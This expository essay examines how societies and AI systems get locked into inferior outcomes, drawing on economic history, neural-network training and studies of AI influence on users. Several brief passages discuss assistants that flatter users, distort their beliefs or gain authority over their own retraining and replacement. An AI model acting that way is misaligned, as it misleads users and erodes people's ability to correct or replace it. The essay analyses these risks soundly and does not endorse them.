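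Laboratory evidence also favours the sceptics. The economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran experimental markets in 2009 and found none in which people stayed with an inferior product, according to *Battle of the Keys* (2021), a post on the blog Jane Takes On History. However, a laboratory cannot easily reproduce years of practice on one keyboard.

### Which mistakes could anyone have avoided?

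Liebowitz and Margolis think much of this dispute comes from using one term for three different claims, which they call degrees of path dependence. They illustrate the three degrees with VHS and Beta, two incompatible video-cassette formats that competed in the 1970s and 1980s. VHS won, and each row of the table gives a different hypothetical reason.

| Degree | Claim | Version of the VHS story |
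|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice had lasting effects but did no harm | The formats were equally good |
| Second | The choice turned out badly, but nobody could have known at the time | Beta later proved to be better |
| Third | People knew of a better option that was worth its cost, and did not take it | Most buyers preferred Beta but did not know that others did too |

They believe that none of these versions is true, because VHS used a larger cassette and could record for longer, which buyers wanted.

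Only third-degree path dependence is a remediable error, because only then could someone have done better with what people knew. In the second-degree case, everyone chose sensibly on the information they had, and changing course now would cost more than it gained. Liebowitz and Margolis include the cost of organising a change. If millions of people would benefit from switching but bringing them together would cost more than the benefit, they do not consider the outcome inefficient. They doubt that anyone has found a real third-degree case.

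The small coal wagons on British railways may be an example of a technology that got stuck. Scott, a historian whose work Puffert summarises, estimates that replacing them with large modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 percent and given society a return of about 24 percent a year. Scott also found that few coal users benefited from small deliveries, which were the historian Van Vleck's reason for defending the small wagons.

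The wagons survived until the government nationalised the railways and mines after the Second World War. Many had belonged to the mines, and the law made railways either carry them or compensate their owners. The railways would also have saved little until most of the wagons were gone. This made organising a change expensive, but largely because of rules that a government could alter. Puffert is not certain that the case meets Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, since nobody has calculated what changing the rules would have cost.

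Their test is useful for deciding whether a government should intervene in a market, but less useful for measuring what a civilisation might lose, because an unforeseeable mistake can do as much harm as a foreseeable one. If reversing a second-degree error would take more resources than anyone can spare, the civilisation would in practice be stuck with an inferior outcome.

The sceptics' evidence also comes mainly from markets, where an owner can profit by leading people to something better. Nobody owns a constitution or a religion in this way, and Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) themselves write that "in nonmarket contexts less is known".

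### A civilisation at its ceiling

By the 13th century China probably had the most productive farming in the world, and it was ahead of Europe in most technologies, but it did not have an industrial revolution. In the early 1970s the historian Mark Elvin argued that late imperial China had fallen into a "high-level equilibrium trap", in which its traditional methods were so refined that there was almost nothing left to improve.

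The argument depends on a fixed amount of land and a growing population. Suppose each worker needs 1 unit of grain a year, and L workers using ordinary methods can grow 10√L units. The population can grow until there are 100 workers, who produce 100 units and eat them all. If better methods double the harvest, those 100 workers produce 200 units and have 100 to spare. The population then grows to 400 workers, who produce 400 units and eat them all, so the surplus is gone. Once farmers have adopted every traditional improvement, society has a large population, little to invest, and labour so cheap that machines cost more than they save.

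The model is one of the historical theories closest to the optimisation picture. An essay on it, *The High-level Equilibrium Trap*, describes the end point as a "local maximum" for the available technology, which a society can leave only through an outside shock.

Elvin's evidence included examples from manufacturing and transport. *Defining the Explicanda in the 'West and the Rest' Debate* (Elvin, 2008) notes that China had water-powered spinning machines with many spindles by the 14th century but had abandoned them by the first half of the Ming dynasty, which began in 1368. In the early 20th century, traditional boats still carried most goods more cheaply than railways on comparable routes.

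The most direct evidence comes from the decades after 1860, when Western machinery reached China. Engineers in Shanghai learned to repair, copy and then design almost every kind. But their machines spread surprisingly little into the countryside, even when manufacturers offered free training. Farmers bought kerosene-powered irrigation pumps mainly where labour was unusually expensive, water had to be raised in two stages, or farms were unusually large. Elvin concludes that the main difficulty was making progress profitable, more than financing it.

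*The Needham Puzzle* (Lin, 1995) uses estimates of farmland per person to show that the timing does not fit the theory well. The estimates are in mu, a Chinese unit of area, and combine land and population counts from slightly different years.

| Period | Farmland per person (mu) |
|---|---|
| Around 1100 | 5.5 |
| Late 14th century | 8.7 |
| Late 16th century | 4.0 |
| Mid-17th century | 7.9 |
| Mid-to-late 19th century | 2.7 |

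Labour-saving inventions did not return when land became more plentiful in the late 14th century, as they should have if crowding had stopped invention. Even when the country was crowded, farmers needed labour-saving tools at busy times, because many had to harvest one crop and plant the next at once.

The surplus had not disappeared either. Lin cites an estimate that 31 percent of China's net output in 1933 was not needed for essential consumption. In the 1950s the government invested about 24 percent of national income while farming was still largely traditional. These figures come from centuries after China supposedly fell into the trap, but they suggest that a crowded country with old farming methods could still save. Other critics point out that landlords and officials took a large share of the harvest in rents and taxes, so we need to explain why they did not invest it.

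*The High-level Equilibrium Trap* makes the more basic objection that Elvin's model cannot explain why nobody invented new techniques, because it assumes that the available ones stay the same. In the grain example, a new fertiliser would raise the ceiling at any time. Lin argues that Chinese inventors relied on experience, which suits a country with many farmers and craftsmen, while Europeans began to combine experiment with science in the 17th century. By 2008 Elvin also gave modern science the central role. On this view, China lacked a new way of searching for techniques, and population pressure was at most part of the reason it did not develop one.

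Historians also disagree about when China fell behind. Kenneth Pomeranz argued that its richest region, the Yangzi delta, was economically level with England as late as 1800, and later moved the date back to the mid-18th century or earlier. *England's Divergence from China's Yangzi Delta*, by Robert Brenner and Christopher Isett, disputes the original claim. If Pomeranz is even roughly right, the delta was doing as well as anywhere in the world for much of the period when, according to Elvin, it was trapped.

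### How long do old events leave a mark?

Since about 2000, economists have looked for the lasting effects of history by comparing many places. A well-designed example is Melissa Dell's *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010). The mita was a forced labour system under which Spain required over 200 Andean communities to send a seventh of their adult men to the mines between 1573 and 1812.

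Dell compared modern districts just inside the old mita boundary with similar ones just outside. Households inside consumed about 25 percent less, and the share of children with stunted growth was about 6 percentage points higher. She attributes part of the gap to the scarcity of large estates inside the boundary. The colonial government kept them out so that they would not compete for workers, while estate owners elsewhere secured roads that still help farmers reach markets.

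Some effects seem to last even longer. *Persecution Perpetuated* (Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth, 2012) found that German towns where people had massacred Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50 were more likely to see attacks on Jews in the 1920s. The connection was weaker in towns with a lot of trade or immigration.

Morgan Kelly's *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) casts doubt on many findings of this kind. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other for many reasons, so 100 districts can contain far less information than 100 independent cases. Kelly re-examined 27 studies from leading journals, replacing the historical variable with random numbers that were similar in nearby places. In most of the studies, these random numbers often explained the modern outcome better than the history did. Dell's comparison across a boundary is less exposed to this problem than a comparison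 of whole countries, but it doesn't avoid the problem completely.

Even a sound result of this kind does not show that an effect is permanent. An effect that halves every 50 years still has about 6 percent of its original strength after 200 years, which a large study might detect. Researchers are also more likely to investigate old events when they already suspect a lasting effect, so the published cases are weak evidence of how often the effects of past events fade.

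### What let people out

People escaped these traps in different ways. In Britain, Parliament settled a dispute over the width of railway track with the Gauge Act of 1846. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) attributes the adoption of the same width in the United States largely to the Union's victory in the Civil War. Puffert gives more weight to the growth of long-distance traffic and cooperation between railway companies.

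Farmers who use chemical pesticides make it hard for their neighbours to rely on predatory insects, because the spray drifts and kills the insects, so a whole area tends to keep one method. Invasions of new pests, or pests that have become resistant to the chemicals, have sometimes broken this pattern. New technology can also make an old contest irrelevant, as discs and streaming did with the contest between video cassette formats.

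Societies often escaped only partly. Wherever railways replaced several track widths with one, they chose one of the earliest. Spain kept its own width because conversion would have cost an estimated $5 billion.

In China the new methods came largely from abroad. Elvin describes Shanghai's foreign businesses as a permanent exhibition of technology, where local firms could learn, borrow money and hire away skilled staff. This contact came with military defeats and humiliation, which also destroyed the old order's prestige among educated young people. Antisemitism persisted less in trading towns, which also fits the idea that outsiders help stuck societies change, although tolerant towns may have attracted more trade to begin with.

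All these escapes took place in a world of many states, so they are weak evidence of how long a trap would last if one system covered the planet. Such a system would have no foreign rivals and could not import ideas. It could still have inventors, internal disagreements and natural disasters, unless its rulers could use advanced AI to control these. Jedlička doubts that AI will lead every country down the same path, because the United States, China and the European Union have different institutions. If that is right, some states will remain outside any one system for some time.

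There are also too few cases to rule out rare permanent traps. Even if historians had 20 clear and independent examples of trapped societies, all of which eventually escaped, that record would be statistically compatible with about one trap in seven being permanent. Historians do not have that many, and they usually recognise a trap only after someone has found a better alternative, so the record may omit traps that nobody has escaped.

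## Can an AI system itself get stuck, and would society get stuck with it?

In the historical cases, people did all the searching and choosing. AI systems now do some of this work, and training such a system is a local search, so the system could get stuck too. A society that relied on it might then get stuck as well.

### Why engineers stopped fearing local minima

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, into an output using adjustable numbers called parameters. Its developers choose a loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are. In gradient descent, a program calculates which way the loss slopes at the current setting, moves every parameter slightly downhill, and repeats. Since a lower loss is better, the danger is stopping at a local minimum where the loss is still high.

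Many researchers used to think that training failed mainly because of poor local minima. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) argued in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* that the usual obstacle is a saddle point, where the slope is zero but the loss still falls in at least one direction, as at the top of a mountain pass.

Their argument depends on the number of directions. Suppose that each direction at a flat point is equally likely to curve up or down. The point is a minimum only if every direction curves up, which has a chance of 1 in 1,024 with 10 directions and about 1 in 10^30 with 100. Large networks have billions. The argument resembles Fisher's reply to Wright about evolution. Real directions are not independent, but physicists had found a similar pattern in random landscapes, where flat points with a high loss almost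 always had ways down and the true minima had losses close to the best possible. Dauphin and colleagues found the same pattern in small networks that classified simple images.

A saddle point can still waste a lot of time. One of their examples is the loss 5x² − y², which is flat at x = 0, y = 0. If training starts at x = 0, y = 0.001 with a step size of 0.1, y grows by 20 percent per step. The loss falls by only about 0.0015 in the first 20 steps, but by about 1 in the first 38. Someone who stopped training after 20 steps might wrongly conclude that the network had reached a minimum.

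Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved under simplifying assumptions that every local minimum of a deep network is also a global one. Without such assumptions, bad minima do exist, and *Local minima in training of neural networks* (2016) gives examples of datasets that produce very poor ones. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, describe families of bad minima in simple two-layer networks, but find that adding parameters makes the best solutions easier to reach.

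The theory has other gaps. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) notes that the result on rare bad minima applies to squared error and does not extend to cross-entropy, the loss that developers normally use for language models. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) shows that some networks can have no bad minima and still be very hard to train on certain problems. Researchers came to worry less about local minima largely because training big networks kept working, and theory explains only part of that success.

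### Would extra dimensions rescue a society?

A society can also change in many directions, so there may be a way around a barrier that looks impassable in a simple drawing. But gradient descent moves all the parameters at once and takes any downhill direction it finds, whereas in a society different people control different choices. The two firms with the old document format would both gain by switching together, but neither can decide for both.

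Suppose a reform needs the consent of 20 groups, and each is independently as likely to gain from it as to lose. The chance that all 20 gain is about 1 in a million. Even among 1,000 unrelated reforms, the chance that at least one benefits every group is only about 0.1 percent. Extra vetoes therefore leave a society with fewer ways to improve, unlike extra parameters, which give an optimiser more. Many more reforms become possible if the winners compensate the losers, but the losers have to trust them to pay.

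A single agent with several goals can face a similar problem. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Intelligence as Trajectory-Dominant Pareto Optimization*, use the term "Pareto trap" for a course that an agent can leave only by temporarily doing worse on at least one goal.

Rulers can also block the ways out on purpose, so the finding that most flat points are saddle points, which have a way down, offers little reassurance to people whose government punishes the first step toward change.

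### Networks that stop learning

Networks can also get stuck through loss of plasticity, in which they become worse at learning anything new after training for a long time. This differs from forgetting, in which they lose what they had already learned.

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes networks trained on thousands of tasks in a row, each to tell two kinds of photograph apart, such as cats and houses. The networks got up to 88 percent right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did little better than a much simpler linear network, and some did worse. In another experiment, a simulated ant-like robot improved at walking for about 3 million time steps and then got worse. After 20 million it failed every trial, although its surroundings had not changed.

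Many units in these networks had become almost inactive. To fix this, the researchers kept resetting a few of the least-used units to random values, in one case about one unit per layer every 200 updates. Networks treated this way kept learning for as long as the experiments ran. Like simulated annealing, the method adds randomness, but only to parts of the network that are doing little.

Language models can lose plasticity too. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation. At intervals, they tested how quickly a copy of each model could learn Vietnamese. All the models eventually learned it more slowly, but the slowdown was fairly small. The larger models improved at first and began to slow later than the smaller ones.

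Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula in which doubling a model's size delays the onset of plasticity loss by about 77 percent. A model with 1 billion parameters would start to lose plasticity after about 1.8 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training, and one with 7 billion after about 9 trillion. Both figures are well outside the range the researchers tested. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports a consistent result, that models with 1 billion parameters became harder to adapt after more than 2 trillion tokens, but it studied a different kind of training. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues do not know what causes the loss. Their model with 12 million parameters lost the most plasticity, but its share of inactive units did not keep rising.

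Developers have usually been able to avoid the problem. In 2024, Dohare and colleagues described the normal practice as freezing a finished model's parameters and training a new network from scratch when there was a lot of new data. This can cost millions of dollars, but it lets engineers start over, which a civilisation can't do.

### Better at fewer problems

A model can also improve on average while losing some of the solutions it could once find. After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers often give it problems with checkable answers and reward correct attempts, which makes similar attempts more likely. They call this stage reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and they call the model before it the base model.

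*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. It measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of solving it within k attempts.

For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2 percent of attempts. After training, it solves one of them 60 percent of the time and never solves the other. Its average pass@1 has risen from 2 to 30 percent, but its pass@256 has fallen from about 99 to 50 percent.

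Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, and tested it on 821 competition math problems.

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt (pass@1) | Solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

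Most of the gain came early in training, before most of the loss. By the end, the model could solve about 43 fewer problems within 256 attempts. Lucky guesses probably do not explain the base model's wider range. Researchers separately checked 25 school-level questions that a base model rarely got right and found that it had produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. Of six training algorithms compared on the same problems, three left pass@256 slightly above the base model's and three left it about 1 to 2 points below. The algorithm used for the table scored 68.3 percent in this comparison, the same as its score after 150 steps, so longer training might have lowered the others' scores too.

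Part of the explanation is that the model learns only from its own attempts. If it solves a problem 1 percent of the time and makes eight attempts, all eight will fail 92 percent of the time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training can then commit the model to another approach before the rare correct one earns a reward.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, agree that models narrow but dispute that they learn nothing new. During training, their model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. The gains are weaker evidence of new learning than they sound, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77 percent chance of failing it 256 times in a row.

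In their other, more persuasive experiment, they trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. With a refined version of the method, the model solved 19 of the 30 problems in a competition within 256 attempts, up from 16. Ordinary training focuses mostly on problems that the model can already solve, so much of the narrowing may come from how developers use the method.

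Researchers still disagree about how much new ability reinforcement learning adds to a model. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that models build new abilities by combining simpler steps they have already mastered, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can take a model beyond what its base model can do. By contrast, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changes a model's final outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), takes the middle position that training mostly sharpens what a model can already do but may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

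The experiments by Yue's and Chen's teams mostly used small models, and larger AI systems have since made discoveries in mathematics, so narrowing on this measure does not imply a low limit on what AI systems can do. The narrowing can also be reversed as long as someone keeps a copy of the base model. Yue's team found that training a model on a stronger model's worked solutions widened its range, much as foreign machinery gave Shanghai's engineers methods they had not found themselves.

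### Assistants that hold on to old values

Developers can test a model's mathematics against known answers, but they have no list of correct values to test against, and values change. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind asked what might happen if everyone had a personal AI assistant that learned its user's values from past behaviour. They built a mathematical model and simulated 1,000 pairs of users and assistants.

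A set of numbers represents each user's values. Another set represents the assistant's picture of them, and a third the values that would best suit current social conditions. At each step:

- The assistant's picture moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's current values.
- The user's values move a fraction α of the way towards the assistant's picture, and a fraction w towards the values that suit current conditions.

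The full model adds the influence of friends and some random exploration. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but it measures how strongly the assistant influences the user.

If conditions change at a steady speed, users end up (α + λ)/(λw) steps behind them, where α is the strength of the assistant's influence and λ is how fast the assistant learns. With the researchers' default values of λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, users are 20 steps behind without the assistant's influence and 120 steps behind at α = 0.5. An assistant that learned faster would do less harm, since raising λ to 0.5 would cut the lag from 120 steps to 40.

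So far, the users have no effect on the conditions they live in. In an extended version, institutions and norms also move towards the average user's values, at a rate κ. Assistants then slow their users, and the slower users slow the norms, which Tomašev and colleagues call "double stagnation". If outside forces alone would change norms at speed v, the eventual speed is

v / [1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)]

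The table applies their equations with the default λ and w and an illustrative κ of 0.05. The middle two columns leave out the feedback from users to norms. In the sudden change, the user and the assistant both start with the old values.

| Assistant's pull (α) | Lag behind steady change | Time until the gap first halves after a sudden change | Speed of norms with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 steps | about 14 steps | 50% of v |
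| 0.1 | 40 steps | about 25 steps | 33% of v |
| 0.5 | 120 steps | about 80 steps | 14% of v |

The speed never reaches zero, and after a single sudden change the gap eventually closes, as long as users learn something from their surroundings and the assistant keeps updating. This is therefore a model of delay more than permanent lock-in, although a long enough delay could do serious harm if conditions were changing quickly.

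The model also assumes that social conditions define the right values. If society were drifting towards persecution, an assistant that held its users to their older values would be protecting them, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. They also assume that everyone has an assistant with the same settings and that no generation replaces another. They propose an assistant that influences its user less and learns faster when the user's values do not match social conditions, but a real assistant would need some way to detect the mismatch.

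All these results come from equations and simulations. The observed evidence comes from earlier experiments on persuasion. Jakesch and colleagues, for example, found that writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views. In an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, short conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. These experiments support the assumption that AI can influence its users, but they do not show that assistants hold people to their old values. In the conspiracy experiment, the AI weakened established beliefs.

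### From a stuck system to a stuck society

Several more things would probably have to happen before a fault in an AI system could trap a society. This sequence is conjecture, and most of the evidence for it is indirect.

Society would start to get stuck when many copies of a system shared one fault. If three independent advisers each overlook a problem 10 percent of the time, all three overlook it only once in 1,000 cases. Three copies of the same adviser might all overlook it once in 10. Rival models would stop the process at this point if they made different mistakes. Having several companies doesn't guarantee that, because their models may have learned from much the same material.

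The fault would then have to survive the system's replacement. Training from scratch restores plasticity, but if the new model learns from text the old one wrote, it may pick up the same slant. Yue's team showed that one model can pass useful reasoning to another, and faults might spread the same way. Inheritance alone would not preserve a slant forever. If each generation kept 90 percent of the previous slant and nothing renewed it, more than half would be gone after seven generations. It would last longer if users absorbed it and wrote it back into the training material. Developers could interrupt this cycle by keeping older human writing and by testing new models against standards the old model did not help set.

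Institutions would also have to depend on the system so heavily that it became hard to stop using it. A hospital might lose the staff who knew how to work without it, and other hospitals might expect records in its format. As with the typewriter keyboard, each user would have a reason to keep the system because others had kept it. Institutions can limit this dependence by making sure some staff can still work without the system, occasionally working without it, and storing records in a form that other systems can read.

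People who depend on an AI system can still stop using it if they accept the disruption. They would lose that option if they gave the system authority to make final decisions, especially about its own retraining or replacement. They could refuse to grant this authority, or grant it only for a fixed period and keep a right of appeal. Refusing is easier early on, while someone else can still do the work.

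Breaking any one of these links would prevent the outcome, so the whole chain is less likely than any single part of it. But nearly all the remedies depend on somebody noticing the fault. A system that can no longer learn will fail at new tasks, which gives its owner a reason to replace it. Outdated values are harder to spot. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, a stronger pull leaves users further behind the world but no further from their assistants, so it gives users no additional reason to stop trusting their assistants. An assistant that flattered its users could make even the existing gap between them harder to see.

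## Could everyday use of AI narrow beliefs and choices without anyone intending it?

A society can lose options without any ruler closing them off or any AI system breaking down. Tomašev and colleagues modelled a "double stagnation" in which assistants lagged behind their users and so held them back. An assistant that kept up perfectly could cause a different problem by repeating back to users what it had just learned from them.

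### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a woman tells a colleague that a shop probably closes early on Mondays. A week later the colleague, who has forgotten where he heard it, tells her the same thing. She becomes more confident, although nobody has checked the shop's hours. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that people and language models could do this to each other on a large scale. Developers train the models on what people write and prefer, people consult the models, and each side treats the other as an independent source.

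Their mathematical model has N agents, one AI and the rest people, all trying to estimate an unknown quantity. In each round, every agent measures the quantity with some random error, then combines its own measurements with the reports it hears. The people hear only from the AI, and the AI hears from everyone. Each agent gives more weight to more confident reports, but first multiplies the reported confidence by a trust weight, which is λ1 for the AI's trust in each person and λ2 for each person's trust in the AI. A weight of 1 means taking the other's belief as seriously as one's own.

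If we express confidence as the number of measurements that would justify it, the rules are:

- A person's confidence is the number of measurements they have made, plus λ2 times the AI's confidence in the previous round.
- The AI's confidence is the number of measurements it has made, plus λ1 times the total confidence of all N − 1 people in the previous round.

Confidence that travels from the people to the AI and back is multiplied by (N − 1)λ1λ2. If this factor is below 1, the returned confidence shrinks with each round trip and everyone's belief approaches the truth. If it is above 1, the returned confidence grows exponentially until it outweighs new measurements, and the group becomes certain of something false. When N = 101 and the trust weights λ1 and λ2 are equal, the factor exceeds 1 once each weight is above 0.1.

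Below the threshold, with weights of 0.05, a person who has made 20 measurements ends up as confident as if they had made 27. Above it, with weights of 0.2, they end up as confident as if they had made about a million, although the whole group has made only 2,020.

The paper states its theorem for each agent's average of its own measurements, but this must be a slip. Those averages don't depend on what anyone else reports, so they always approach the truth. The proof is about the combined beliefs, which can end up wrong.

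"False" here means only "not exactly true". With weights of 0.2, the first two rounds supply about three-quarters of everyone's eventual belief, and later measurements hardly change it. But those two rounds contain 202 independent measurements, so the group's typical error is less than a tenth of a single measurement's. After 20 rounds, the users' error is almost 90 times what their confidence implies, so they have no idea that they are wrong. They would be badly wrong if the early evidence misled everyone in the same direction, because better evidence would come too late to correct them.

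Whether a real system passes the threshold depends on how the AI learns. In the model, the AI adds up people's confidence, so a hundred users who agree count as a hundred sources. If it instead averaged their confidence, giving each user a weight of 1/(N − 1), then (N − 1)λ1λ2 would fall to λ2, and false certainty would require people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people also discount large groups, and may pay less attention to a poll of 5 million than to five friends.

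In the main model, trust never changes. In an appendix version, trust can differ between people and change slowly, but only if it always stays above the threshold. Nobody in either version works out that they are hearing their own opinions and corrects for it.

AI systems can learn to make this correction. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) trained language models to track where reports came from, then put them in a loop in which one to three simulated people repeated each AI report without adding evidence. The training reduced the resulting errors by 65 to 91 percent on average. Repeats are harder to identify outside a simulation, though. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that developers can keep machine-written text out of their training data, but cannot make people independent of AI advice they have already taken.

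### Simulated believers and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They gave 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, opinions taken from Reddit on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an expert, but it drew its opinions from the other 100. As the rounds went on, the group converged near one extreme on every topic.

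The instructions helped produce this result. Under them, each copy had to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words and could not answer that the issue was complex. The copies also received no new evidence. We can therefore learn little from the simulation about how often or how far real people would converge.

For evidence from real users, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations. It covers 167,062 people who used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models through a website over about a year. A program extracted more than 5 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. The researchers measured diversity by how far apart two randomly picked concepts usually were on the tree. The main tests used only the 2.5 percent of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

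The diversity of these value-laden concepts fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers included every kind of concept, diversity fell in both groups. They then checked whether the trend changed suddenly on the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model, since gradual changes in who uses a chatbot, or what for, should not cause a sudden change on one day. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could test.

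The results for individual users were weaker. The researchers took the most active 1 percent of users and tested whether each version change made their messages less diverse, using six combinations of measures and filters. All six estimates were negative, but only two were statistically significant, and the estimate for the main measure was not (p = 0.07). The six estimates overlap considerably, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be.

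The breaks could also have other causes. A new version might be better at certain tasks and so attract different requests. What people type is an imperfect guide to what they believe, since a student who spends a month asking about one essay on capital punishment still has other moral opinions. Qiu and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary and say they are not sure why diversity dropped. The models are also old now, and people use chatbots for much more than they did then.

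### Better ideas, less variety

Having some people work with AI and others without it is a more direct way to learn how AI affects people's ideas, but many studies in this field don't do this. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), for instance, compared ideas written by AI with ideas written by people, and found that the AI's ideas were less varied in all five datasets. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites research in which human essays added roughly two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4.

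In these comparisons, AI does all the writing. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that most of the studies it reviews have this design. People who work with AI can reject or change its suggestions.

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants. In the studies where people worked with AI, they scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on creativity than people who did not use it, but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen AI user would score higher than a randomly chosen non-user about 58 percent of the time on creativity and about 27 percent of the time on diversity. The diversity figure is based on only six results, all from older models.

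The effect also depends on what people use AI for. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors. Some worked alone, some received ideas from AI, and others thought of their own metaphors and used AI only to help explain them. The researchers measured how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others on the same topic.

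| How people worked | Similarity, native speakers | Similarity, non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggested ideas | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI polished their own ideas | 0.426 | 0.409 |

If we define variety as 1 minus similarity, AI's ideas reduced it by about 6 percent among native speakers and 9 percent among non-native speakers. Non-native speakers had been the more varied group, but most of that difference disappeared. When AI only polished people's own ideas, the loss of variety was too small to distinguish from chance, but the polished explanations did become more alike. When the researchers compared metaphors and explanations together, people whose ideas AI had polished were also less varied than people who worked alone.

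Dong and Yakura also tried replacing the writers with AI personas of the same age, education and first language. The best set of personas produced about 75 percent as much variety as people working without AI, and less variety than people who had taken their ideas from AI.

Judges generally rated a writer's work as more creative when AI had suggested the ideas. Each writer therefore gains by accepting AI's suggestions, even though the collection becomes less varied. The writers are in much the same position as the two crews that overfished their lake. Non-native speakers who used AI in their own language were an exception. Their ratings improved, and their metaphors were, if anything, slightly more varied than those of non-native speakers who used it in English.

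Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of 52,000 chess players, in which feedback from AI improved individual play but led players towards similar opening moves. If those openings are better, the players may have lost little of value. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) examined 880,000 texts. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), it found that language models made writing simpler and more uniform in style but left its core content the same.

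Mixing people with AI may also preserve variety that AI alone would lose. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes experiments in which networks of participants revised one another's stories. AI-only networks lost diversity, while mixed networks balanced creativity and diversity better. In preliminary experiments on how opinions spread, mixed networks also ended up less polarised. Lower polarisation is welcome if the concern is hostility between camps, but it could also mean that opinions had moved closer together.

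### Assistants that agree too much

Opinions could also become entrenched without becoming more alike. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) warns that chatbots that avoid disagreement could give each user a personal echo chamber. Each person would come across fewer reasons to change their mind, but a measure of collective diversity might show no change because people would still differ from one another.

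*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for signs of undue influence. An automated tool rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs or to take over their moral judgements or personal decisions. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort beliefs, which fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations received. At that rate, 100 million conversations would include up to 100,000 such conversations.

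The tool measured potential harm, and the researchers usually could not see what users did next. In the few cases where they could, some users had sent personal messages that Claude wrote for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause may be a change in who leaves ratings or in how much users trust AI. Users also approved of the moderate and severe cases more often than average. A company that trains its assistant to please users could therefore make the problem worse without meaning to, and customer complaints would not correct it.

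Sharma and colleagues distinguish this from losing power permanently, because someone who accepts bad advice can still reject it later. But they suggest the two are connected, because teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone, even if what the teams produced no longer reflected their human members' values. A growing share of important work would then move away from what people want.

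### When institutions need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this worry to whole societies, arguing that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if AI improves only gradually and no AI system tries to seize power. Economies, states and cultures now serve people tolerably well, partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible reason may matter more: these institutions cannot work without people.

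In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Companies therefore need people as workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs guards who will obey orders. Cultures need people to carry them on, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear along with them.

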